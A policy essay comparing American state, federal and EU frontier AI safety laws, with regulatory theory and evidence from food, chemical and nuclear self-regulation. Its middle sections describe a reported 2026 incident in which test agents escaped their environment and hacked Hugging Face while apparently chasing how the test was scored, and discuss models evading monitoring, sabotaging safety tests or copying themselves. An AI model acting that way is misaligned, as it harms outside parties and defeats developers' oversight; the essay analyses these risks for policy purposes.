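| Risk assessment during internal use | Own plan, summaries to the state | Own plan, summaries to the state | Own plan from 2028, summaries to the state | Covers risks from development and use | Own plan above a federal minimum, summaries to the government |
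| Safeguards | Own plan | Own plan | Own plan from 2028 | Direct duty to mitigate risks | Own plan above a federal minimum, outside assessment for the largest firms |
| Protection of model weights | Own plan | Own plan | Own plan from 2028 | Direct duty of adequate cybersecurity | Own plan above a federal minimum |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay, Code sets deadlines by severity | Within 72 hours |
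| Whistleblower protection | Direct duty | None | Direct duty | In the Code | None |
| Safety research | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Halting when safeguards fall short | Only if the firm's plan promises it | Only if the firm's plan promises it | Only if the firm's plan promises it, from 2028 | Code: go ahead only if the firm judges the risk acceptable | Only if the firm's plan promises it, but the government could order a suspension |

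The state laws share most of their wording, and much of it describes what leading companies were already doing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state, European and voluntary rules, found that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch".

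A law that copies industry practice also copies its omissions. All three state laws cover only the three kinds of catastrophe listed in SB 53. Firms have no duty to look for other kinds, and the search for unknown risks was already among the weakest parts of the companies' own frameworks. European law covers a wider set of harms, including large-scale manipulation, according to CSIS, but it is also limited to the harms it lists.

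### Assessments and safeguards

None of the American texts requires a firm to assess a model's risks before training starts. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins to train a large enough model, but its framework must describe a review only for decisions to deploy the model or use it extensively inside the company. A firm can therefore finish training a model before it has to consider whether training it was too risky. Before training, a developer cannot test the model itself, but it can extrapolate from smaller models and decide how secure its computers need to be.

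SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their models better than its light-touch reputation suggests. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months. It can choose a different reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing, whereas the New York State Legislature required officials' agreement for a different schedule. Because the duty is only to summarise "any assessment", a developer can reduce what it has to report by assessing less.

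The state laws let each firm choose its own safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would go further by having a new Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for frameworks and by requiring the largest developers to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, safeguards would be adequate if they ensured that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

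This test counts the public's losses, which an indifferent firm ignores, but it lets a developer impose more danger on everyone else the more useful its model seems. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $500 billion and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. If another safeguard would cost $1 billion and halve the risk, it would save $50 billion in expected losses, but the test does not require it. A better test would be whether any further safeguard is worth its cost.

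The law has less to add on protecting model weights, because developers already have a commercial reason to prevent their theft. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, while SB 53 requires the firm to describe its practices. Both rules mainly address people stealing or tampering with the model, and a firm that is good at preventing this may still be bad at keeping the model from escaping on its own.

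### Whistleblowers, research and the duty to halt

Whistleblower protection differs from the other duties because it relies on the conscience of individual employees, who may care about catastrophic risk even if their company does not. Under SB 53, a developer may not stop a covered employee from reporting, or punish them for reporting, a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the firm has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

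The whistleblower protection applies only to a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices something alarming may therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The Illinois General Assembly adopted a similar definition. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, and the FRONTIER Act appears to have none either, based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

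No law in the table requires firms to do safety research. The closest provision in SB 53 concerns CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster that would support safe and ethical AI, but the plan depends on money in the state budget and imposes no duty on developers. A legislature could make every firm spend a fixed share of its research budget on safety. Accountants could check the spending, but an indifferent firm would probably relabel work it wanted to do anyway, such as making its products more reliable.

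This omission is serious because the other duties depend on research. The law can require a firm to manage the risk of losing control of a model, but the firm can only use methods that somebody has discovered. Public funding might produce those methods even if no firm chose to help, although outside researchers would need access to the most capable models, which the companies control.

Halting is the most expensive precaution, and no state law requires it. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept that provision. California's SB 53 makes a firm's own promise to halt legally binding, because breaking its framework is a violation. But the firm can delete the promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.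 The law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause unilaterally less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

The European Code is stricter, since companies that sign it commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But they write the criteria for that judgement themselves, so an indifferent signatory would probably find most risks acceptable.

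### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) also reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. The models were running as many separate agents. METR, which investigated the attack, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

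An AI system attacked another company without its developer's permission, which is close to what the legislators who wrote SB 53 feared. Yet California said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The definition of a "critical safety incident" explains why. The State of California requires a report of any of these events:

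- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to elicit this, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

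The July attack looks most like a loss of control, because the agents left the place where OpenAI had put them and did something it had not authorised. But the loss of control did not count, because nobody was physically hurt.

The attack did not count as a materialised catastrophe either. California's list of conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but the law also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, so a model could break into a hundred companies without reaching the threshold.

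The provision on deception is the hardest to rule out. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, so the exception for tests designed to elicit deception would not obviously apply. But escaping from a test environment need not involve deceiving anyone, and the state would also have had to find that the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A bold regulator might have argued that it did, but an indifferent firm would have interpreted the provision in its own favour and not reported the incident.

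The law did not require OpenAI to disclose its role, so the disclosure was voluntary, though not necessarily made purely out of good will. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and an outside investigator might have traced it to OpenAI. If Hugging Face had never noticed the attack, OpenAI would have found it much easier to stay silent.

A further flaw is that both the 15-day and the 72-hour reporting deadlines depend on what the developer has found out. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the attack had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by 4 August, three weeks after it ended. A 72-hour rule would have brought that forward to 23 July, but Hugging Face would still have known about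 the attack before OpenAI did. A firm that monitors its agents badly discovers incidents late, so its reports are due late, and it never has to report the incidents it fails to discover.

New York and Illinois copied California's definition almost word for word, including the requirement of death or bodily injury. Their shorter deadlines would have made no difference in July, because neither law would have required a report. None of the three laws requires a developer to notify a company that its model has attacked.

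The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the attack. Its definition includes "loss of control of such model" without mentioning injury, and it also drops the injury requirement for stolen weights. But its list of definitions does not explain "loss of control", so a developer could argue that agents pursuing the goal of their test, however aggressively, were never out of control.

A company can violate SB 53 even when an event does not qualify as a reportable incident. OpenAI's framework has to describe how the company manages the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use. If the company broke that framework, it violated the law whether or not anyone was hurt. The state may be able to punish such a failure afterward, but this does not warn officials in time to act.

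### Why release is too late

Several duties in these laws begin when a company deploys a model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Sharing the model with an outside evaluator does not count. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments before or at deployment, so a model it never deploys triggers no public report. The public may therefore learn least about the models a company found too dangerous to sell, such as OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

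Imposing duties only when a model is released makes sense for misuse by customers, because hundreds of millions of users are much more likely than a few thousand employees to include someone who wants to build a biological weapon. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because an unreleased model may have more computing power, fewer restrictions and better access to valuable systems than the version customers eventually get. Release is also too late to start guarding against theft, since thieves can steal a model on the day its training ends.

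An unreleased model can also help build its successor. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when AI systems do most of the work with little human involvement. A model with a hidden flaw may pass it on to its successor, and people may not notice if the model also helps test that successor. The company might build several generations of models before releasing one. The published risk assessment would then describe only the last generation, and a quarterly summary could be out of date before an official read it.

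A release trigger also lets the firm decide when the law applies. If publishing a risk assessment would be embarrassing, an indifferent firm can delay release and keep using the model in its own research. It loses some sales but gets a head start on its next product. Stricter duties at release make delay more attractive, unless equally strict duties apply to internal use.

The FRONTIER Act would do the most to close this gap. It would require firms to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally, and it would require the largest firms' outside assessors to examine internal use as well as release. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the government could also suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

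The bill would also bar large developers from developing a frontier model without registering, as the RAISE Act will in New York. But registration mostly identifies the company, its owners and the people to contact. Officials would not learn from it what the company's models can do.

### Repairs proposed after the attack

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to prevent the model from circumventing internal controls. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law.

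The duty to monitor is the most valuable part of the request. Under the present law, a firm gains an advantage from not looking, because it can avoid reports by failing to notice what its agents are doing. A duty to monitor would reduce that advantage and require every firm to do what careful firms already do by choice. OpenAI has a commercial reason to want this, since a company that has to pay for better monitoring after a public embarrassment would like its competitors to pay for it too, but that is no reason to reject the idea.

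OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident is much too narrow, however. According to Constantin, it covers only conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential data. OpenAI drew the definition around its own recent accident, the Hugging Face attack, and it leaves out a model that sabotages its own developer's safety tests or copies itself onto a server the developer rents. Either could be a more alarming sign of lost control than a break-in, even if it exposed no outsider's data.

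A simpler fix would be to delete "causing death or bodily injury" from California's definition, so that any loss of control was reportable. The legislature would then need to define loss of control. The definition could, for example, cover a model that takes significant action outside the limits its developer has set, whether or not the model is pursuing the goal it was given. That would rule out the argument that the July agents were only trying too hard to pass their test.

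*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the federal FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Her version would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. A separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require certain developers to submit reports to the Secretary of Commerce.

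The provision on recursive self-improvement would fill a gap, since no American law now mentions the practice. Officials could learn how much of a company's research its AI systems were doing and whether people still checked the results. But a duty to disclose the practice would not limit it. A firm could report that its models had designed, trained and tested their successor almost unaided, and then continue developing models the same way.

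### Cost, secrecy and too many reports

There is a serious case against wider duties, mainly because they would take up the time of scarce experts. Few people can tell whether an agent's odd behaviour is dangerous, and a firm that assigns them to write reports takes them away from fixing the problem. Money is a smaller concern, since a company with revenue above $500 million can afford the paperwork. If the law required monitoring of every training run, it would also slow down harmless experiments, including those meant to make models safer.

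Keeping these reports secret also matters. A report on an unreleased model may describe abilities that competitors and foreign governments do not know about, and an account of how a model escaped could help someone reproduce the escape. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, teams that know more about one another's capabilities take greater risks, so a leak could harm the public as well as the company. California's legislature accepted much of this argument. It exempted incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law, and it told officials to limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

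This protection has a drawback, because other developers cannot learn from an accident they never hear about. California's first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until January 2027, New York's until 2028 and Illinois's until 2029. By contrast, Anthropic and Meta revealed their own breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. The announcement may have prompted them to check their records or made it harder to justify staying silent, and a confidential report to a state office would not have had either effect.

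Too many reports could be as bad as too few. Suppose that five developers each run 100,000 automated tests a day and that in one test in a thousand an agent does something outside its instructions. If the law required a report of every such event, the developers would file 500 reports a day, or 182,500 a year. Twenty analysts, each reading four reports a day for 250 days a year, could read 20,000. A report of a real emergency would have about a one in nine chance of being read, unless the office had some way to pick it out. An indifferent firm might even prefer this, because it could disclose its worst incident among thousands of trivial ones and truthfully claim to have complied.

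These numbers are invented, but a rule that covered every irregularity would create a real problem. The problem does not justify waiting until someone is injured. A law could require an urgent report whenever a model gained unauthorised access to a computer outside the company, and ask for other irregularities as quarterly totals. The July attack would then have produced one urgent report. CSIS notes that the European Code already varies its deadlines with the severity of the incident.

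The objection that reports would take up scarce experts' time is harder to answer. Nobody has shown that an hour spent on a report improves safety more than an hour spent on the model, and at a careful firm it may not. But an indifferent firm would not have spent that hour on safety anyway, so the objection is weakest for the firms that the law needs to reach.

### Banning superintelligence instead

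Some legislators have concluded that no list of duties would be enough, and have proposed bills to ban superintelligence, which usually means AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement in favour of such a ban, to last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for building it.

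The case for a ban starts from the limits of safety research. Every duty discussed so far assumes that a firm that tries hard enough can make its model acceptably safe, or can at least tell that it has failed. Supporters of a ban believe that *q*, the amount by which a safeguard lowers the probability of catastrophe, is close to zero for every known method of controlling a superintelligent system. If they are right, a firm could assess the risk, publish its framework, protect its weights and report each incident on time, and still lose control of the system. A larger penalty would only make firms more diligent in using methods that do not work.

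Compliance with a ban would also depend less on a firm's motives, because refraining from a project takes no curiosity or effort. Looking for unknown dangers takes both, and a court cannot easily measure them.

Lawmakers would have to define what a ban on training superintelligence covered. Models improve gradually, and developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. The ban could therefore leave a firm unsure whether its next model was legal, and a firm indifferent to the risk would assume that it was. A limit on training computation would be clearer, but as rough a proxy for danger as the compute thresholds in current law. Opponents would add that a ban gives up whatever benefits superintelligence might bring, including medical discoveries that could save many lives.

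The other duties would still be necessary under a ban, because officials could not enforce it without knowing which models companies were training and using internally, and whether AI systems were building their successors. To learn this, officials would need most of the reporting rules that current law lacks.

Supporters of a ban and supporters of conduct duties disagree partly about who has to prove what. Under SB 53, a firm may continue unless its own framework requires it to stop. Under a ban like the one the institute proposed, nobody may build superintelligence until scientists outside the firm are satisfied that it is safe. Such a ban would add the duty to halt that the state laws lack, and take the decision to resume away from the company that stands to profit from it.

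## Rules that depend on the firm's own judgement

American frontier AI laws mostly leave the choice of safeguards to the developer, which must write down its approach and follow it. Legislators had other options. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort safety rules by the stage at which government intervenes in a company's work. Technology-based rules prescribe the safeguard, performance-based rules prescribe the result, and management-based rules require the firm to plan.

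### Three rules for protecting model weights

A technology-based rule might require developers to encrypt their model weights, keep them on computers with no direct connection to the internet, and have a second person approve any copying. A firm knows exactly what to do, and an inspector can quickly check compliance. Such rules work well if firms run similar operations and the technology is stable. Otherwise they demand too much of some firms and too little of others. A company that keeps its model in one building could comply easily, while one that serves customers from rented data centres on three continents might find it impossible. A spy could still steal the weights from a compliant firm by bribing two employees, and an indifferent firm would see little reason to do more than the law requires.

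A performance-based rule would hold the developer responsible for any theft of its weights and leave the method of protection to the firm. This gives the firm a reason to find the cheapest protection that works, including methods no official has thought of. But the government has to be able to measure the result. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so even the developer may never learn of the theft. A year without a theft also proves little if nobody made a serious attempt. The law could instead require the developer's security to withstand an attempted theft by professional hackers with a fixed budget. That would be a better rule, although a foreign intelligence service could spend more than any test's budget.

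A management-based rule would require the developer to work out who might try to steal its model weights and how, choose safeguards, train its staff and correct whatever goes wrong. The firm can fit the plan to its own buildings and suppliers, and change it when attackers change their methods. The rule fails if the firm would rather not find weaknesses that are expensive to fix, and if officials cannot tell a thorough plan from a superficial one.

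### Why legislators chose plans

According to Coglianese and Lazer, the case for management-based rules is strongest where government can neither measure results cheaply nor find a safeguard that suits everyone. Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition, because regulators cannot wait for catastrophes to happen and then count them. It is less obvious that it meets the second, because only a small number of companies build frontier models, whereas one of their examples, a federal rule on chemical accidents, covers more than 25,000 workplaces. The speed of change is a better reason to avoid fixed safeguards. A rule written for the chatbots of 2023 would have contained little that applied to hundreds of agents leaving a test environment and breaking into another company.

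*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's decision to rely on companies' own plans in SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 leaves the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims, and the evidence helps legislators write the next law.

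This is a good argument for passing a law like SB 53 first, but a weaker one for relying on such a law permanently, which Singer and colleagues do not recommend. They want California to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Some claims would also remain hard to verify even with more staff. If a firm says that its tests found no dangerous knowledge of biology, an official can check that it ran the tests, but it is much harder to check that better tests would also have found nothing.

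The careers of the report's contributors illustrate how scarce the expertise is. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, now works at OpenAI. Both worked on the report before they moved, though a sceptical reader may still wonder whether such people are inclined to trust the companies. Another writer, Michael Chen, went to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. Expertise can also move to government, then, and a legislature could pay for more of it.

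### How an indifferent firm would write its plan

A law that requires a firm to write a safety plan still depends on the voluntary attention it was meant to replace, because the plan contains only the knowledge the firm decides to put into it. An indifferent firm could comply fully by listing a few well-known hazards, setting high thresholds for acting on them, promising the safeguards it already has, and keeping those promises. The public would be no better protected than before.

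Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to show when this happens. Planning costs the firm *C*ₚ. Carrying out the plan brings a payoff, *M*, which may be negative and which the firm learns only after planning. Without regulation, the firm plans if it expects *M* to exceed *C*ₚ, and carries out the plan if *M* turns out to be positive. Government can penalise a failure to plan, a failure to follow the plan, or both.

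If a firm would profit from carrying out a plan but would not otherwise have made one, government only has to enforce the planning. Massachusetts has done this since 1989 with its Toxics Use Reduction Act. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) explains that industry negotiated the law to avoid outright bans on toxic chemicals. The law requires firms to study their use of these chemicals and plan to reduce it, but does not require them to follow the plans. The state designed the process to help firms find reductions that made economic sense for them, and about 80% of facilities in one survey had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

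A developer has some reason of its own to protect its model weights, because theft hurts it. It has less reason to stop a stranger from using the model to make a pathogen, since the safeguards use computing power, annoy legitimate biologists and bring in little revenue. A firm indifferent to the risk would neither plan these safeguards nor carry them out, so the law has to enforce both steps. Coglianese and Lazer call this the most demanding case for a regulator and probably the most common.

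Enforcing only the second step can backfire. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million to it. The expected gain is $100,000, and the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning will reveal something useful only to the public, on which the regulator would make the firm spend $2 million. The firm now expects to lose $100,000 by planning, so it would rather not plan.

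SB 53 requires large developers to write a plan as well as follow it, so they cannot avoid planning altogether. But they still have a financial reason not to investigate each additional question. A firm that runs a harder test and discovers that its model can help design a pathogen may have committed itself to expensive safeguards that it might have avoided by running an easier test.

American meat plants have worked under a rule of this kind since the late 1990s. Each plant has to identify where contamination could enter its process, set limits at those points and record what it does. In 2000 and 2001, the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44. Of these, 42 had not completed their hazard analysis. The sample was less than 1% of all plants, and some may have been willing to do the analysis but lacked the skill. Still, the plants failed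 most often at the step that required them to look for hazards themselves. Coglianese and Lazer note that a firm's expertise is most valuable for hidden hazards, which are also the hazards it can most easily leave out.

### Evidence from food and chemicals

The food rule seems to have done some good even though many plants did not fully comply. After it took effect, the share of samples containing Salmonella fell by 10% to 60%, depending on the type of meat. The combined incidence of seven bacterial foodborne illnesses fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. But these figures have no comparison group, and the department had also set its own limits for Salmonella, so the declines cannot all be attributed to planning.

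Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, had a better comparison, because 14 states adopted laws during the 1990s that required plants to plan for the control of toxic chemicals and other states did not. She found that, among just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, those under the laws reduced their toxic releases more than the others and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. This is good evidence that a duty to plan can change what firms do, although states that pass such laws may differ from the rest in other ways.

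The data also come from the plants themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Some of the improvement might therefore reflect changes in reporting rather than in actual releases.

Bennear studied laws, but today's safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, which the chemical industry has also tried. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989, with public confidence in the industry falling, the Chemical Manufacturers Association created a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's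 board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme did not require outside checks, and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme had worked, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. It compared each facility's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with those expected from a facility of the same size in the same line of business. Participating firms, of which there were 130 in 1990 and 160 in 1996, tended to be dirtier than their peers to begin with, and they then improved more slowly than firms outside the programme.

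That last gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between facilities. Their data therefore do not establish that Responsible Care made its members worse, but they provide no evidence that it made them better. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so Responsible Care would have looked very successful without comparing members with non-members.

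King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen" that makes careless firms look like careful ones. They contrast it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body run by the American nuclear industry that the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful. The institute had fewer members, they competed less, and it could call on a federal regulator. It twice showed the regulator its own assessment of a member, and one of these cases ended in a shutdown order. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they compete much harder than the power companies did.

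The chemical industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). This reply was reasonable, and in effect it conceded the criticism. King later concluded in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes need outside coercion and impartial checks on compliance.

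Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, provide the evidence least favourable to relying on a firm's own judgement. They studied American industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records, the closest real equivalent to the indifferent firm, were significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on a firm's good motives but cannot replace traditional deterrence.

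Pollution is also easier to regulate than catastrophic risk. Plants emit it every day in measurable quantities, and cutting a ton at one plant does as much good as cutting a similar ton at another, so a law that improves the average firm is worth having. But a single careless AI developer might cause a catastrophe, no matter how much the others had improved.

### Whether law weakens good motives

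Law might make careful firms do less, even if it can make careless firms do more. The usual evidence is an experiment that the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000 as *A Fine Is a Price*. They studied ten day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six centres introduced a small fine, and the number of late parents roughly doubled. It stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them think of the extra time as something they had bought.

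Similarly, an engineer at an AI company who used to test a model until she was satisfied might now test it only until the form was complete. But the analogy is limited, partly because the fine was small. A fine large enough to outweigh the convenience of being late would presumably have brought the parents back on time, whether or not they felt guilty. Companies also have to consider lawyers, directors and competitors, which parents don't. And the worry applies only to firms that already care, because an indifferent firm has no good motive to lose.

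Most evidence about companies suggests the opposite. Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton studied fourteen pulp and paper mills in several countries for *Shades of Green* (2003). Many of the mills had gone further than the law required, partly because neighbours and campaigners could make trouble for them and partly because managers expected the rules to become stricter. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and over-compliance*, found that credible enforcement of pollution limits also made plants that were already within the limits discharge even less. Caution could explain this, since a plant whose discharges vary from day to day needs a margin below the limit.

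From 1991 to 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency ran a voluntary programme called 33/50, which asked firms to cut their releases of 17 of the several hundred chemicals it tracked. Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that firms took part to avoid enforcement, deter boycotts and head off new regulation, but no sign that they did so to attract environmentally minded customers. Sam (2009) cites research showing that plants in richer communities did significantly more than the law required to limit water pollution.

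If AI companies behave like these manufacturers, much of their voluntary attention to catastrophic risk is a response to laws they expect or fear. A first statute would not weaken that motive as long as a stricter one could follow, but a federal law that settled the matter for years and barred the states from going further might well weaken it. Pressure from customers probably wouldn't replace it, since few of the manufacturers' customers chose cleaner firms even when the pollution was visible.

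These studies do not fully resolve the worry about the engineer. They measured pollution, which a firm can reduce without anyone becoming more curious, so they cannot show whether people look less widely for dangers once a law specifies where to look.

### Minimum content and advance approval

The simplest way to improve a weak plan is to specify what it must contain. Massachusetts asks firms only for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency is stricter about accident plans at chemical facilities, and lists eight matters that the operating procedures must cover, including emergency shutdown and the consequences of departing from normal operation. An AI law could likewise name the hazards every developer must assess, require tests in which the model has extra training and good tools, and demand a number, such as a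 maximum success rate for jailbreaks, where frameworks now use the word "appropriate".

As the list gets more detailed, it becomes more like a technology-based rule and less able to adapt. To deal with this, the Department of Agriculture has meat plants write their own plans but also takes samples and sets limits for Salmonella and E. coli. An AI law could likewise let a developer design its own security but require that security to withstand the hired hackers.

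Officials could also approve each plan before it takes effect. Canada does this for fish processors. The US Food and Drug Administration, which has less money for the task, reads the plans only afterwards. Two large offices at the Department of Agriculture estimated that they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. But those officials had thousands of plants to cover, while an AI regulator might have a dozen companies, so advance approval would be far more practical for AI than for food. It would stop an indifferent firm from operating for years under a plan nobody had read. It would also cause delays, including for a firm that wanted to replace a safeguard with a better one.

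### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. If the law required one before a developer could train or use a frontier model, the developer would have to persuade an official that it was safe to continue. Under a law like SB 53, the developer can continue unless an official shows that it has broken a rule.

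The burden of proof matters most where the science is incomplete. Nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a highly capable model would not deceive the people testing it. Under a plan-based law, a firm can write that it is researching the problem and carry on. If the law required a safety case, the firm would have to solve the problem or wait until somebody else did. Even a firm indifferent to catastrophic risk would then have a commercial reason to pay for safety research.

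A developer required to submit a safety case still writes the argument and chooses the evidence. In 2006, a fire aboard a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan killed all fourteen people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. This happened even though none of them wanted a crash. An AI developer indifferent to catastrophic risk would have the same temptation to assume its system was safe, and more money at stake.

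How much a developer must prove in a safety case thus depends on the official who reviews it. An official who accepts current methods as the best available will grant permission to a developer that has proved very little. Insisting on real proof, however, may amount to banning the most capable models until the science improves. Supporters of a ban would welcome that result, but a legislature ought to decide on it openly.

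### A duty of care

Instead of listing precautions, a law could require each developer to take reasonable care. American courts often explain this duty with a formula from the judge Learned Hand, under which a firm is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it could expect to prevent. In the notation of the indifferent firm, the developer would have to install a safeguard whenever

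*C* < *qH*,

where *C* is the safeguard's cost, *q* is the amount by which it lowers the probability of catastrophe, and *H* is the harm to everyone else. The duty therefore makes the firm count a loss it would otherwise ignore. It can also cover dangers that no statute mentions, because a precaution can be reasonable even if nobody has written it down.

This duty is hard to apply because somebody has to estimate *q*. A court can look at thousands of accidents to estimate it for car brakes, but experts might disagree by a factor of a hundred about an untried method of controlling an AI system, and the indifferent firm would hire those with the lowest estimate. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and a catastrophe would cost the public $1 trillion. The firm has to install the safeguard if *q* is above one in ten thousand. If the estimates run from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand,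 it is unclear whether the firm has to install it.

Courts also look at what comparable firms do, so a developer that skips a test all its competitors run will find the omission hard to defend. But if the whole industry fails to look for some danger, each firm's failure seems normal. A judge can find an entire industry careless, as Learned Hand did in a case about tugboats without radios, but radios already existed and were cheap. A judge would need much more confidence to fault developers for not inventing a method of controlling their models.

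### Making executives answer for the plan

Personal liability would put pressure on the people who decide how thoroughly a firm looks for risks. A company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but an executive would have to serve a prison sentence personally. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive of an American public company must certify its financial reports and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. A legislature could require a similar certificate for safety frameworks.

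An executive's signature achieves little unless it is backed by a penalty. Under Responsible Care, chief executives signed their companies' annual self-assessments, and King and Lenox still found no improvement relative to other firms. An executive who faced a penalty would probably ask subordinates harder questions before signing.

An executive who is liable only for the dangers she knows about has a reason not to look for them. She could tell her staff to keep speculative worries out of writing, which would make the company less safe than if she had never had to sign anything. It would be better to make her liable for failing to take reasonable steps to discover the danger, but a court would then have to decide which steps were reasonable, and would face the same uncertainty as under a duty of care.

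### Compulsory spending on safety research

A rule could also require a developer to devote a fixed share of its computing power to safety research. OpenAI voluntarily pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023, over four years, for work on controlling superintelligent systems. Some researchers have proposed that companies spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

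In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models what such a rule might achieve. The imaginary company begins with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. Capability rises for 18 months, and the danger rises with it. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger, so earlier research reduces it for longer. If the company would otherwise have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, moving computing power from customers to early safety research lowers that chance to 51%. A starting chance of 25% falls to 14%. Customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months.

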